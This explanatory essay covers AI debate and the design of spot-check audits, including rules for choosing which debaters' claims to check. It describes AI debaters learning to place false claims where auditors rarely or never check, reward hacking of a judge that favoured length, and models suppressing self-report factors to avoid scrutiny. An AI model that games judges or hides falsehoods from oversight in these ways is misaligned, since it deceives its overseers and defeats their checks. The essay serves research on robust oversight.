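# AI debaters that lie where spot-checks cannot reach

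## AI debate, spot-checks, and the debater that anticipates them

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions the supervisor could not answer alone. Two models argue for their answers before a judge, either a human or a weaker model, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. It has become the best-known scheme in scalable oversight, the field that studies how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

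A verdict covers a whole debate, so a debater can win even if one of its claims is false and nobody notices. One proposed safeguard is the spot-check, or audit. After the debate, an auditor samples a few claims, compares them with better evidence than the judge had, and cuts the reward of a debater whose claim turns out to be false, regardless of who won. But nobody can check everything, so a debater may learn to make false claims only where the auditor doesn't check.

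### How the debate game works

In the 2018 game, both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Two strong opponents pick out the one line of argument that decides the choice, so the judge only has to assess the point where it ends, rather than survey every argument for every destination.

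The proposal's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, the hope is that in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A mathematical example shows why one might believe the claim. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below some large number. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too. Bob says which one, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge can test that number, even though the judge could never have counted all the primes.

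Theorists have since tried to design protocols that secure this advantage. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original framework let the honest side simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In their protocols, the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest side with exponentially many. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol under which honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning the best one whatever the opponent does. Both approaches still depend on human judgments of small sub-claims. In slides on their protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

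In the 2018 proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either of them to lie. Many later experiments assign sides instead. For example, the debater prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes winning the primary objective and forbids a debater to concede or abandon its assigned statement. A debater assigned the wrong side can still keep each separate claim true by selecting its claims carefully, but fewer true claims support its side.

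### What the verdict leaves unpunished

According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), debate gives a model reason to tell the truth if it knows that its opponent can catch a lie and convincingly refute it. This is demanding because the opponent has to notice the false claim, have room to answer it, and persuade a judge who knows less than either debater. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that the approach assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Even a successful refutation may not affect the outcome if the judge considers the point minor and decides the debate on other grounds.

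Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour only when the other player has revealed it. They also note that when only winning counts, a player who is behind benefits from taking risks, as in Go, and that lying may be one of them.

Experiments with human judges give some idea of how often judges accept a wrong answer. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described debates between students about long stories that the judge could read only in quoted excerpts. Judges reached about 84% accuracy in the later stages, after months of practice, but in 6 or 7% of questions they confidently chose the wrong answer. Bowman's group rewards AI debaters according to the judge's confidence, so the wrong side would have received a high reward in each of those debates. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable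 Experts* (2023), the source of these figures, observes that optimal debaters should never lie if lies really are easier to refute than truths, but that the study's own debaters, though strong, were not optimal.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of what a model learns when it is rewarded for winning. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward; reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task.) The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems against a weaker, frozen judge. In the baseline, the model wrote solutions alone and soon learned to produce wrong ones that the judge accepted. In the debate version, a second copy of the model attacked each solution, and the judge could tell right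 answers from wrong ones for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% in the baseline and 74.7% with debate, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

This is encouraging for debate, but in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's attacks grew longer until it won on almost all prompts, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. Their judge also ruled only on the final answer, not the reasoning, so the solver would not necessarily have been penalised for a false step on the way to a correct answer.

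As evidence on the other side, the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that judges get better at finding the truth as debaters get better at winning. But that result concerns the answers judges choose, and judges can pick the right answer more often while the winning arguments still contain false claims. A correct verdict doesn't help a reader who later relies on one of those claims.

### A penalty outside the verdict

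Bowman compares AI debate with a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. Trials enforce honesty through perjury law as well as the verdict. The U.S. Code's *Perjury generally* section covers a person under oath who willfully states "any material matter which he does not believe to be true", regardless of who wins the case. The Congressional Research Service (2024) puts the maximum sentence at five years and notes that the general federal law against false statements does not cover what advocates and parties say in court proceedings.

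Professional discipline partly serves that purpose for advocates. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a tribunal, or offering evidence they know to be false. Commentary from the D.C. Bar adds that advocates do not vouch for the evidence in a case, but may personally assert something only when they know it is true or believe it is true after a reasonably diligent inquiry. A lawyer may therefore argue a weak case as hard as the rules allow, but can be sanctioned for inventing a fact even if the client won.

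The spot-check gives AI debaters a counterpart to these sanctions. Write $W$ for the reward a debater earns from the verdict, $k$ for the number of its claims that checks find false, and $F$ for the penalty per claim. The debater's total reward is then

$$R = W - F k.$$

The second term still applies when the debater wins. The closest existing experiment is probably the quotation checker in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which compares each quotation with the source text and labels it verified or unverified in later rounds. But it checks every quotation, so there are no unchecked ones for a debater to anticipate, and a bad quotation is labeled without a separate penalty.

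The legal comparison fails in one important way, because perjury depends on what the witness believed, whereas a spot-check compares a claim with evidence. The penalty is therefore the same for an honest mistake as for a deliberate falsehood, and "lie" in this literature often means only a false claim.

The penalty also means the game is no longer zero-sum. The verdict still divides a fixed reward between the two debaters, but every false claim that an auditor exposes reduces their combined total. Irving and colleagues were wary of such games because, without a prior definition of honesty, two agents that were both rewarded for acting honestly could collude on falsehoods that sound consistent. Outside evidence addresses this concern for the claims it can settle. A similar problem remains for other claims, since both debaters avoid penalties if they stick to what no auditor can check.

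### The audit-aware debater

A debater is audit-aware if its rate of false claims depends on how likely an auditor is to check a claim or an episode (one complete debate). The definition concerns only behaviour, so a debater can meet it without conscious intent or any internal representation of an auditor.

The dependence can arise at the level of single claims. Within one debate, a model might report published figures accurately but embellish what experts privately think, because figures come with a source that somebody can look up. The dependence can also follow topics. If the auditor has good databases for cancer trials and poor ones for rare diseases, a debater might be accurate throughout debates on cancer trials and careless throughout debates on rare diseases. At the broadest level, the debater makes true claims in debates that look like audited ones and false claims in the rest. This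 would require some degree of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell, or its habit of guessing, that it is being tested. This last form is the hardest to detect from the audit itself, because all the claims in audited debates would be true, including those the auditor did not sample.

Ordinary training could produce any of these. Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely when it has earned more reward than the alternatives in similar contexts. Early in training, a debater might make false claims at the same rate everywhere, and each might slightly raise its chance of winning, since an invented fact can fit the case exactly. When a false claim cites a published figure, a check sometimes exposes it and the debater loses reward, so over many debates such claims become rarer. When a false claim rests on unpublished results, no check ever exposes it, so only the small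 gain from the verdict affects the reward, and such claims become more common. This requires only that some feature of the text correlates with checks and that the model can respond to that feature.

Kenton and colleagues' long-winded critic probably developed in much this way, with length as the feature. The one experiment in the 2018 proposal is an even simpler case, because its players had no training. Two players saw a handwritten digit hidden from the judge and took turns revealing pixels, which they could not misreport. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the lies that succeeded were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let players reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest player could not show the dark spot that would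 have ruled out an 8. The liar was a search procedure, and it succeeded mostly where the rules kept the honest player from revealing the evidence against it.

Experiments would be needed to establish whether spot-checks push a language model's falsehoods into unchecked claims. A penalty that lowers the reward for a whole debate is a crude signal, because the true claims lose reward along with the false one. The same weights also produce every claim, so accuracy learned on published figures might carry over to other claims.

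### Rarely checked and uncheckable claims

A false claim can escape spot-checks because the auditor seldom checks or because a check would not expose it. The audit probability is the chance that the auditor checks a given claim, and the detection power is the chance that a check exposes a false claim. The average penalty for a false claim is the penalty for being caught multiplied by both probabilities.

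For a claim that auditors could check but rarely do, detection power is high and audit probability is low. Paying for more checks raises the audit probability, and a heavier penalty can make up for checks that remain few. For an uncheckable claim, no available check has useful detection power, so doubling the number of checks doesn't help. A heavier penalty may do harm, because checks also have a false-alarm rate, the chance of marking a true claim false. When an auditor can do no better than guess, true claims lose as much reward as false ones. The 2018 proposal gives an extreme example, in which two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails because nobody ever reveals the coin.

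The boundary between checkable and uncheckable claims can move, since a claim about an unpublished trial becomes checkable once the data are published. Some arguments also fall in between, such as the obfuscated arguments that *Debate update* describes, in which almost any single step that someone checks is correct although the argument as a whole is dishonest. Still, the distinction affects what an auditor can infer from a clean record. If a thousand random checks find no false claims, and the debater could not predict which claims would be checked, the result is strong evidence about the unchecked claims in the same pool but hardly any evidence about claims that no check could have settled.

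### A debate with ten claims

Suppose two models debate whether a new drug slows chronic kidney disease, before a judge with no medical training. (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* already tested AI debate on disputed claims about COVID-19, as well as climate change.) The debater arguing for the drug makes ten claims, each of which helps its case if the judge believes it.

| Claim | What the debater asserts | What an auditor could consult |
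|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main result of the first published trial | The journal article |
| 2 | The main result of the second published trial | The journal article |
| 3 | The rate of serious side effects | Published safety data |
| 4 | The usual speed of decline without treatment | A published patient registry |
| 5 | The effect of the older standard drug | A published meta-analysis |
| 6 | The share of patients who stopped treatment | The trials' published tables |
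| 7 | Interim results of a trial still under way | Nothing available |
| 8 | The manufacturer's internal laboratory findings | Nothing available |
| 9 | That a blood marker is a fair stand-in for kidney failure | Expert judgment, which is divided |
| 10 | That the benefit justifies the risk in older patients | Expert judgment, which is divided |

Published data can settle the first six claims. The last four are uncheckable for now, two because the results are unpublished and two because they depend on judgment. A debater in training could easily learn to tell the two kinds apart, because the wording of each claim makes its kind fairly plain. The auditor can make two checks per debate. It can use both on the first six claims, where a check can expose a false one, or draw from all ten and accept that some checks will land on claims nobody can settle.

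## Rules for choosing what to check, in theory and in tests on language models

The auditor in the kidney-drug debate needs an audit rule, a procedure that sets each claim's chance of being checked. If both of its checks go to the six published figures, a false figure has a one-in-three chance of being caught, and a lie in the other four claims has no chance. Training can teach a debater which lies are penalized, so a sensible way to compare rules is by which false claims still benefit the debater once it has fully adapted to each rule.

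### Uniform random draws

Under the simplest rule, the auditor picks two of the ten claims at random, so each has a 20% chance of being checked. The debater can't lower that chance by rewording a claim or moving it somewhere less prominent. But checks on claims 7 to 10 find nothing, so the expected penalty is $0.2F$ for a false figure and zero for an invented interim result. The debater can also add thirty true but trivial claims, such as that the kidneys filter blood. Two checks among forty claims give each a 5% chance, which cuts the risk to a single false claim by three quarters.

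An auditor can defeat padding by limiting the length of the debate or by checking a fixed fraction of the claims, though the second option requires many checks in a long debate. Someone also has to divide the debate into claims. If the debater does this, it can pack several falsehoods into one claim and risk only one penalty.

Much of the theory of random checks comes from peer grading, in which students mark each other's essays and a teaching assistant re-marks a few. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analysed a scheme that pays students for agreeing with the assistant when the assistant checks, and pays them a fixed amount otherwise. A student can read the essay carefully, at an effort cost of $c$, or glance at its length and spelling for free. If a checked grade earns $y_h$ on average after careful reading and $y_l$ after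 a glance, careful reading pays when

$$p\,(y_h - y_l) \ge c,$$

where $p$ is the audit probability. Other students' behaviour doesn't appear in this condition. Once $p$ is high enough, honest effort is the best choice for each student whatever the rest do.

The main alternative, peer prediction, rewards students for agreeing with one another, which they can do just as well by all grading on length. Gao and colleagues proved that combining spot-checks with any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined takes at least as many checks as spot-checks alone and gives a weaker guarantee. A debater's rebuttal is also a kind of peer assessment, so the result is some reason to want a penalty that doesn't depend on the opponent. The comparison is loose, though, because debaters, unlike these students, gain by disagreeing.

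In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute how general the result is. They cite earlier work in which peer prediction was competitive with randomly checking 20% of tasks when people could vary their effort continuously and competed for ranked prizes. They also note that very few checks are enough if penalties are harsh, but that in most real applications pay can't fall below zero. A training reward can be negative, so AI developers can use harsher penalties than teachers can, at least where false alarms are rare.

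### Fixed shares for each topic

An auditor that checks claims uniformly at random may miss a small topic for a long time. It can prevent this by reserving a share of the checks for each topic or kind of claim, but the debater can then learn the rates and put its false claims where the rate is low compared with what it gains from a lie.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, worked out how far this goes for an agency that pays benefits. The agency announces how often it audits each category of application. An applicant who falsely claims category $k$ receives a payment and risks a penalty, so the false claim is worth

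$$\text{pay}_k - p_k\,\text{pen}_k.$$

This value is the same for every liar, whatever their true category, so they all choose the category where it is highest, and extra audits in other categories achieve nothing. An efficient schedule makes the value nearly equal across the categories that might attract liars.

In a debate, then, a judge should check a claim more often the more a debater gains by lying about it. Suppose that, before any penalty, a false side-effect rate adds 0.3 to a debater's expected reward and a false dropout figure adds 0.1. Suppose also that a check always exposes a false claim and that the penalty is 1. If the judge audits both kinds of claim at a rate of 15%, lying about side effects raises the expected reward by 0.15 and lying about dropouts lowers it by 0.05, so a well-adapted debater lies only about side effects. Rates of 25% and 5% use the same number of checks,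 but each lie still gains 0.05. Removing the gain from both lies takes rates of 30% and 10%. If the debater can also invent an interim trial result that cannot be checked, no audit rate reduces the gain from that lie, which may then be the best one available.

A small shortfall in the audit budget can greatly increase lying. In one example from Das and colleagues, a low-type applicant receives 1 for honesty and 2 for falsely claiming to be the high type, minus a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes the lie. At an audit rate of $p$, lying is worth $2-4p$ on average, so every low-type applicant lies if the rate is below 25% and none does if it is above. A model in training would probably change more gradually. Still, when the agency's budget is below such a threshold, universal lying is an equilibrium under every audit policy within that budget.

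An auditor could wait for the claims to come in before choosing what to check. If an unusual number of debates this month cited interim results, for example, it could move checks to those debates. Das and colleagues proved that this flexibility gains the agency nothing if penalties don't grow proportionally faster than payments across the categories and no single applicant can shift the totals. The second condition suits a benefits programme with many thousands of applicants. It suits training less well, because one model may write every transcript, so a change in its habits can shift the totals.

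### Checks aimed at important or suspicious claims

One seemingly natural rule is to check the claims that the argument depends on or that look doubtful. This rule is report-dependent, meaning that what a debater says changes what the auditor checks. That is because the auditor mostly learns from the debaters which claims the argument depends on.

The fullest analysis of such rules concerns models' reports about themselves. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input (a factor) had influenced the answer. A checker can test a rating by altering the factor several times and counting how often the answer changes. In the paper's running example, a model predicts which of two candidates an employer will hire. Changing a candidate's race and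 sex does not change the prediction, so that factor's true influence is 0. Removing the job's punctuality requirement reverses the prediction, so that factor's true influence is 1.

Let $\Delta_j$ be the true influence of factor $j$, defined as the probability that altering it changes the answer, and let $r_j$ be the model's rating. The checker makes $n$ alterations, and a share $\hat D_j$ of them change the answer. The model then loses $(r_j-\hat D_j)^2$, which averages

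$$(r_j-\Delta_j)^2 + c_j, \qquad c_j=\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}.$$

A truthful rating makes the first term zero. The term $c_j$ is noise from the small number of alterations, and it penalizes truthful models too. If each factor has a fixed chance of being checked, the expected penalty from this noise is the same whatever the model reports, so the model does best by reporting truthfully.

Suppose that the checker can make $k$ checks and distributes them in proportion to the ratings, so that factor $j$ receives $k r_j/\sum_l r_l$ checks on average. A factor rated 0 receives no checks, and a report of all zeros triggers none. With $k=1$, three alterations per check, and two factors that each have an influence of one half, a truthful model loses about 0.083 on average, purely from noise, while a model that rates everything 0 loses nothing. The all-zero report therefore does better than the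 truthful one, even though the scoring rule penalises every misreport that the checker examines.

An obvious fix is to give the model a bonus $B$ for each reported factor that a check covers. This removes the model's incentive to omit factors but also rewards it for inventing them. A factor with no influence and a rating of $r$ scores $B-r^2$ whenever the checker examines it, which is positive for any rating between 0 and $\sqrt{B}$. The model does best by claiming a moderate influence for factors that had none.

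A debater facing checks on its most important claims could respond similarly, by stating its true claims boldly and putting the false one in a subordinate clause. The rule also hurts an honest debater, because checks on its central claims can raise false alarms, which correspond to the noise term. Debate has one advantage, which is that a claim nobody notices doesn't win, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models lose nothing by staying silent. A lying debater therefore has to make its false claim prominent to the judge but not to the auditor, which is possible only if the two measure importance differently.

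The auditor could therefore ask the judge which claims decided the verdict. This is harder for a debater to manipulate, but when the judge is a language model, its answer is the kind of self-report that Zhang and colleagues found unreliable. Checks on suspicious-looking claims may catch crude inventions early in training, but the false claims that survive are then the ones that look ordinary.

Report-dependent rules do not always backfire. For peer grading, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) proved in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* that such a rule can need fewer checks than a fixed rate and still make honest effort the best choice for every student. Suppose a careful reader finds an essay good 70% of the time, two careful readers both find it bad 20% of the time, and reading takes effort worth 5% of the reward. Their formula for a fixed rate then requires checks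 on 50% of grades. Checking about 14% of the "good" grades and 32% of the "bad" ones is also enough. A lazy student would guess "good", which is usually right, and the uneven rates make that guess less profitable.

The disagreement with Zhang and colleagues probably comes from how a check affects whoever is checked. In this grading scheme, a student earns a reward only when the assistant checks the grade and agrees with it, so students have no reason to avoid checks as such. Zhang and colleagues' models can only lose from a check, and so can a debater facing a spot-check penalty. A developer could change this by rewarding debaters for claims that pass a check, but debaters would then have a reason to add safe, trivial truths. Zarkoob and colleagues warn that complex checking rules create new ways to manipulate the outcome.

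### Checks that the opponent nominates

In the prime-counting game, Bob points the judge to the half of the range where Alice's count is wrong. A spot-check could work similarly, with each debater naming one of the other's claims after the debate for the auditor to check. An opponent with similar abilities and access to the same evidence is often well placed to know which claim is false.

But if nominations are free, Bob may as well name a claim even when he has no idea whether it is false. He may also have lied himself. If both debaters share one budget, every check that he draws onto Alice's true claims is a check that can't land on his own false ones. A charge for failed challenges addresses both problems. Say that Bob gains $g$ if the check marks the claim false and loses $h$ if the claim survives. He thinks the claim is false with probability $q$, the check has detection power $d$, and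 its false-alarm rate is $f$. Challenging pays when

$$q\,d + (1-q)\,f > \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

If the charge is a quarter of the prize, the right-hand side is 0.2. For a published figure with $d=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, Bob then gains by challenging anything he considers at least 18% likely to be false, which seems a reasonable standard. But if experts disagree about the claim, and the check marks such claims false 30% of the time whether or not they are, the left-hand side is 0.3 for any $q$, and Bob profits from challenging claims he knows to be true. The auditor can stop this by raising the charge above about 0.43 of the prize, but a high charge also protects liars. When the charge equals the prize, even someone certain that a claim is false gains nothing by requesting a check that exposes half of all false claims and raises no false alarms.

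Here the debater can learn to exploit its opponent's ignorance. It can safely invent an unpublished result if the opponent can't tell that it is invented, and two copies of one model may share the same mistaken beliefs. Obfuscated arguments are also safe, because an opponent may be sure that a twenty-step argument is wrong somewhere and still consider each step only 5% likely to be the faulty one, so no single challenge is worth the penalty. Since penalties reduce the debaters' combined reward, the two might also settle into never challenging each other. None of the grading and benefits models above includes a rival who can call for a check, so they don't show how large the penalty for a challenge should be.

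### Mixing rules, with an audit floor

An auditor can combine a targeted rule with an audit floor, a minimum probability of checking each claim whatever the debater says. In the drug debate, the auditor could use one of its two checks on the claim the opponent nominates and the other on a claim drawn at random from all ten. Each claim then has at least a 10% chance of being checked, even if the debater words it modestly or the opponent is ignorant.

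Zhang and colleagues analysed a floor of this kind for their self-reports. The checker gives a share $\alpha$ of its $k$ checks to the $m$ factors equally and the rest in proportion to the ratings, so that factor $j$ receives on average

$$\alpha\,\frac{k}{m} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{k\,r_j}{\sum_l r_l}$$

checks. Rating everything 0 no longer avoids scrutiny. Their theorem states that a truthful report earns more than complete silence when

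$$\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_j \Delta_j^2 \;>\; \frac{1-\alpha}{S}\sum_j \Delta_j c_j, \qquad S=\sum_j\Delta_j.$$

The left side is the penalty for silence when the floor exposes hidden influence. The right side is the noise penalty a truthful report incurs by attracting targeted checks.

Zhang and colleagues describe the required floor as small, but it can be large when the checks are noisy. With five factors, two with an influence of one half and three with none, the formula requires a floor of more than 45% of the budget at three alterations per check. The floor falls to 20% at ten alterations and rises to 71% at one. If every influence is exactly 0 or 1, there is no noise and any positive floor is enough. For debate, the equivalent advice is to measure the false-alarm rate before choosing a floor.

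The theorem also compares the truth only with complete silence, so it doesn't rule out partial distortion. Zhang and colleagues tested partial distortions numerically and found that truth did better once the floor reached 10%. But truth can't be exactly optimal in every case. Understating a factor very slightly adds almost nothing to the loss, which is the square of the gap, and if that factor is noisier than the others, the understatement moves some of the targeted checks to less noisy ones. Only a rule that ignores the ratings removes this incentive.

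Zhang and colleagues computed the best possible report for 4,000 records of real models' answers to see how a perfectly rational reporter would behave. Under proportional checks, this simulated agent suppressed 36.9% of the factors to zero and rated the other 63.1% truthfully. Those figures probably understate the problem, because the agent seems to have suppressed nearly every factor that mattered and been truthful mainly about factors whose correct rating was 0 anyway. With a bonus for disclosure, which rewards inflating factors that have no influence, the agent inflated exactly 63.1% of the factors.

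Choosing checks independently of the agent's report made all of its ratings truthful, and a 10% floor made about 98% of them truthful. A 10% floor was also enough under two other standard scoring rules. This may be because the measured influences were mostly 0 or 1, as they are in all four published case studies. On questions about social bias, merging the checker's five factors into two raised suppression under proportional checks from 43% to 80%, although the floor corrected it in both cases. Debaters might likewise behave differently depending on whether an auditor divides the debate into a few broad claims or many narrow ones.

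The minimum chance of a check need not be the same for every factor. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to factors that are critical for safety or that models have tended to under-report. These weights should come from outside the reports. If the auditor recalculates them each month from the latest debates, the debater's statements this month affect next month's checks, so the rule again depends on the reports, over a longer period. A 10% minimum only deters lies that gain less than a tenth of the penalty, because the average penalty must exceed the gain to deter a lie.

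### How language models responded

Zhang and colleagues also gave the choice to five language models, three from Alibaba's Qwen series and two from DeepSeek. Each model saw a description of the audit rule and a menu of possible reports, including the truthful one, one that rated everything 0 and one that rated everything high. When the menu listed each report's expected reward, the models overwhelmingly chose the all-0 report under proportional checks and the truthful one under report-independent checks. But the prompt told them to pick the option with the highest expected reward shown, so the test mostly showed that they could identify the highest listed number.

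When the models had to work out the rewards from the description, they chose the truthful report much less often and adapted far less to the checking rule. In a repeated version with feedback on their scores, proportional checks led to more suppression than checks that did not depend on the report. For the two strongest models, this gap appeared early and lasted through 20 rounds.

The weak response to a bare description is only limited reassurance about training, because reinforcement learning can find the best strategy without the reasoning a model needs when it reads a prompt. A more basic limitation is that these experiments studied self-reports, not debates. They had no opponent and no judge to persuade, and the only gain from a false report was a better score from the checker.

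Some misleading reports appeared without any incentive to mislead. One question said that Helen had failed the mathematical part of an engineering interview and John had excelled, then asked who was good at mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John and rated the candidates' gender 0 as a factor, but altering their gender changed its answer. Checks made in proportion to the ratings would never have examined gender, while a minimum chance of checking every factor would sometimes have done so. Something similar could happen in debate if a model's honest mistakes fall where auditors seldom look.

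*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested a setting with a clearer conflict of interest. One copy of GPT-4.1 played a trader who proposed deals and attached up to four checkable claims, such as whether the deal was a hedge or a speculation. Another played a risk manager who approved or rejected them. There was a 30% chance of an audit, which covered either one randomly chosen claim or all of them. Among the approved deals, 0.6% broke the limits under one-claim audits and 1.0% under full audits, a difference well within the variation between runs. The paper concludes that the prospect of a single random check was enough to discipline all the claims.

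Their own figures make this doubtful. In the main experiment, bad approvals also stayed below 1% when the manager never audited anything. The one-claim audits never failed, while 26% of the full audits did. If each failure came from a single false claim, a randomly chosen claim should fail at least a quarter as often as a full audit, or roughly 20 times in the 300 or so audits that the design implies. A plausible explanation is that most failures were inconsistencies between claims, which a check on one claim can't detect. In that case the single check could detect almost nothing, and bad approvals were rare for some other reason, perhaps because the trader seldom misreported or because the manager's approval rules were conservative. The simulation also assumed that every audit had perfect evidence.

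### When to draw the sample, and what to keep secret

A random draw protects an audit only if the debater can't learn the result while it is still writing. The safest order is to finish the debate, freeze the transcript, have someone other than the debaters divide it into claims, and only then draw the sample. The same applies to choosing which debates to audit. If the auditor decides in advance to audit next week's questions on cancer trials, a debater can tell from the topic that it will be audited.

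Checks between turns can leak information too. Suppose the auditor has two checks per debate and announces each result as it arrives. Once both results are out, a debater can lie in its last speech without risk of a check. One remedy is to decide separately for each claim whether to check it, with, say, a 20% chance each time. Earlier checks then reveal nothing about later ones, although the number of checks will vary from debate to debate.

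An auditor gains more from hiding which cases it will check than from hiding the rule for choosing them. Das and colleagues' agency tells every applicant its audit rates and can still deter lying if its budget is large enough, because no applicant knows who will be audited. In training, the rates wouldn't stay secret anyway, because thousands of rewards and penalties reflect them. Zhang and colleagues note that a known audit rule could become a target for optimisation, so they recommend including a component that doesn't depend on what is reported. An auditor should therefore pick a rule that still works when the debater knows it in full.

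### Waiting for better evidence

If the auditor keeps the transcript of the drug debate, it can check claim 7 when the ongoing trial publishes its results, perhaps in two years. A debater whose reward included penalties for claims later found false would have a reason to be careful about any claim that future evidence might settle.

Training, however, needs rewards soon after the behaviour. By the time the trial's results are published, the developer may have updated the model many times or replaced it. The developer can still use the old transcripts to train a successor, which would then learn that inventing interim results tends to be penalised, but the model that made the claim escapes the penalty. A debater could also favour claims that are settled very late or never. Honest debaters could be penalised too, because an accurate summary of today's evidence may turn out false when a larger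 trial reverses it. Bańka and Chudziak leave audits with delayed or noisy evidence to future work.

### Claims whose answers only the auditor knows

The auditor can get some of the benefit of delayed evidence immediately by getting the answer in advance. For example, a manufacturer might share internal laboratory findings about a drug in confidence, and the auditor could then include debates about that drug among the rest. Claim 8 would look uncheckable to the debater, but the auditor could check it against the findings. Debates about past events can also work if the results came out after the debater's training data ends.

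If the auditor holds the answer for one in twenty such claims and checks all of those, an invented finding has a 5% chance of being caught, up from zero. A heavy penalty can make that chance enough to deter a debater from lying. A debater that has never seen the findings can avoid the risk by not asserting them, as an honest debater would anyway.

Peer-grading researchers call tasks with known answers "golden tasks". Zarkoob and colleagues point out that an earlier mechanism built on them relies on graders following the same strategy for every task. An audit-aware debater violates that assumption once it can tell golden tasks from the rest, which may differ in age, phrasing, or subject, since companies are willing to share data only on some subjects. How well current models recognise such differences is a question about evaluation awareness. The auditor can make recognition harder by collecting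 private answers across the full range of subjects and dates, at considerable expense. Even then, the auditor cannot check claims 9 and 10, because no company's files contain the answer to whether a drug's benefit justifies its risk in older patients.

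## Complexity theory: when a few random checks are enough

Even an auditor with a sound audit rule has to decide how many checks to pay for. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the claims in a debate is false, and the auditor draws $k$ claims at random with replacement, so it may draw the same one twice. If a check exposes every false claim it lands on, the chance of at least one exposure is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

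If one of a debate's 100 claims is false, an auditor who draws claims at random, with repeats allowed, needs 299 draws for a 95% chance of finding it. An auditor who never draws the same claim twice still has to check 95. But if the debater's conclusion can be false only if at least 10% of its claims are false, 29 draws are enough to give a 95% chance of catching a false claim when the conclusion is false, whether the debate has a hundred claims or a million.

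If the auditor draws claims at random after the debate ends, the debater cannot change these figures by choosing where to put its false claims. The figures depend on how many false claims it needs. Weaker checks require more draws. If a check exposes only a share $d$ of the false claims it lands on, $\varepsilon d$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in the formula, so checks that miss half of all falsehoods take 59 draws where perfect ones took 29.

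### What a clean record shows

Auditors who have found no false claims often want to know how many there could still be. If 5% of claims were false, 59 random checks would all come back clean only 4.8% of the time. After 59 clean checks, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of claims are false. For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of clean checks gives the approximate limit, so 300 clean checks put it at about 1%. The 95% refers to how often the method gives a correct limit, not to the probability that this particular debater is honest, so an auditor who began with strong suspicions should keep some of them.

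The bound covers only claims that the auditor could have drawn and that a check would have exposed if false. Suppose there are many debates like the one about the kidney drug, each with ten claims, of which only six are published figures the auditor can check. If the auditor draws from all the claims and finds nothing in 59 checks, it can conclude that falsehoods a check would expose make up at most 5% of all claims, or about 8% of the published figures. The 40% of claims it can't check could all be false without being detected, so as many as 45% of all claims could be false.

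False alarms distort the record in the other direction. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, a debater that never lied would get through 59 checks cleanly only about one time in twenty. Finding one claim that really is false among the 59 raises the bound only from 5% to just under 8%.

Even 5% may be far too many. A debate with forty claims could then contain two false ones, and if the conclusion depends on either, the record gives little reason to trust it. Complexity theorists, who study how much work it takes to solve or verify a problem, have found ways to make a lie take up more of the text or to direct the check to the lie.

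### Making one lie spread

Probabilistically checkable proofs, which date from the 1990s, rewrite a proof in a format that stops a liar from confining an error to one spot. The main theorem, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise it, covers any problem whose solutions a computer can verify in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. A solution to such a problem can be encoded so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful test of it, and the verifier can repeat the test to make it as reliable as they want.

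Polynomials show how this is possible. For any list of 100 numbers, there is a polynomial of degree at most 99 that passes through them, and its values at 10,000 points can be written out in a table. Two different polynomials of degree at most 99 agree at no more than 99 points, so changing one number in the list changes at least 9,901 entries in the table. An error in 1% of the list becomes an error in 99% of the table, and a check at one random point will almost certainly hit it. However, a liar could write down a table that matches no polynomial of degree at most 99, and much of the difficulty of the theorem is in detecting this with only a few reads.

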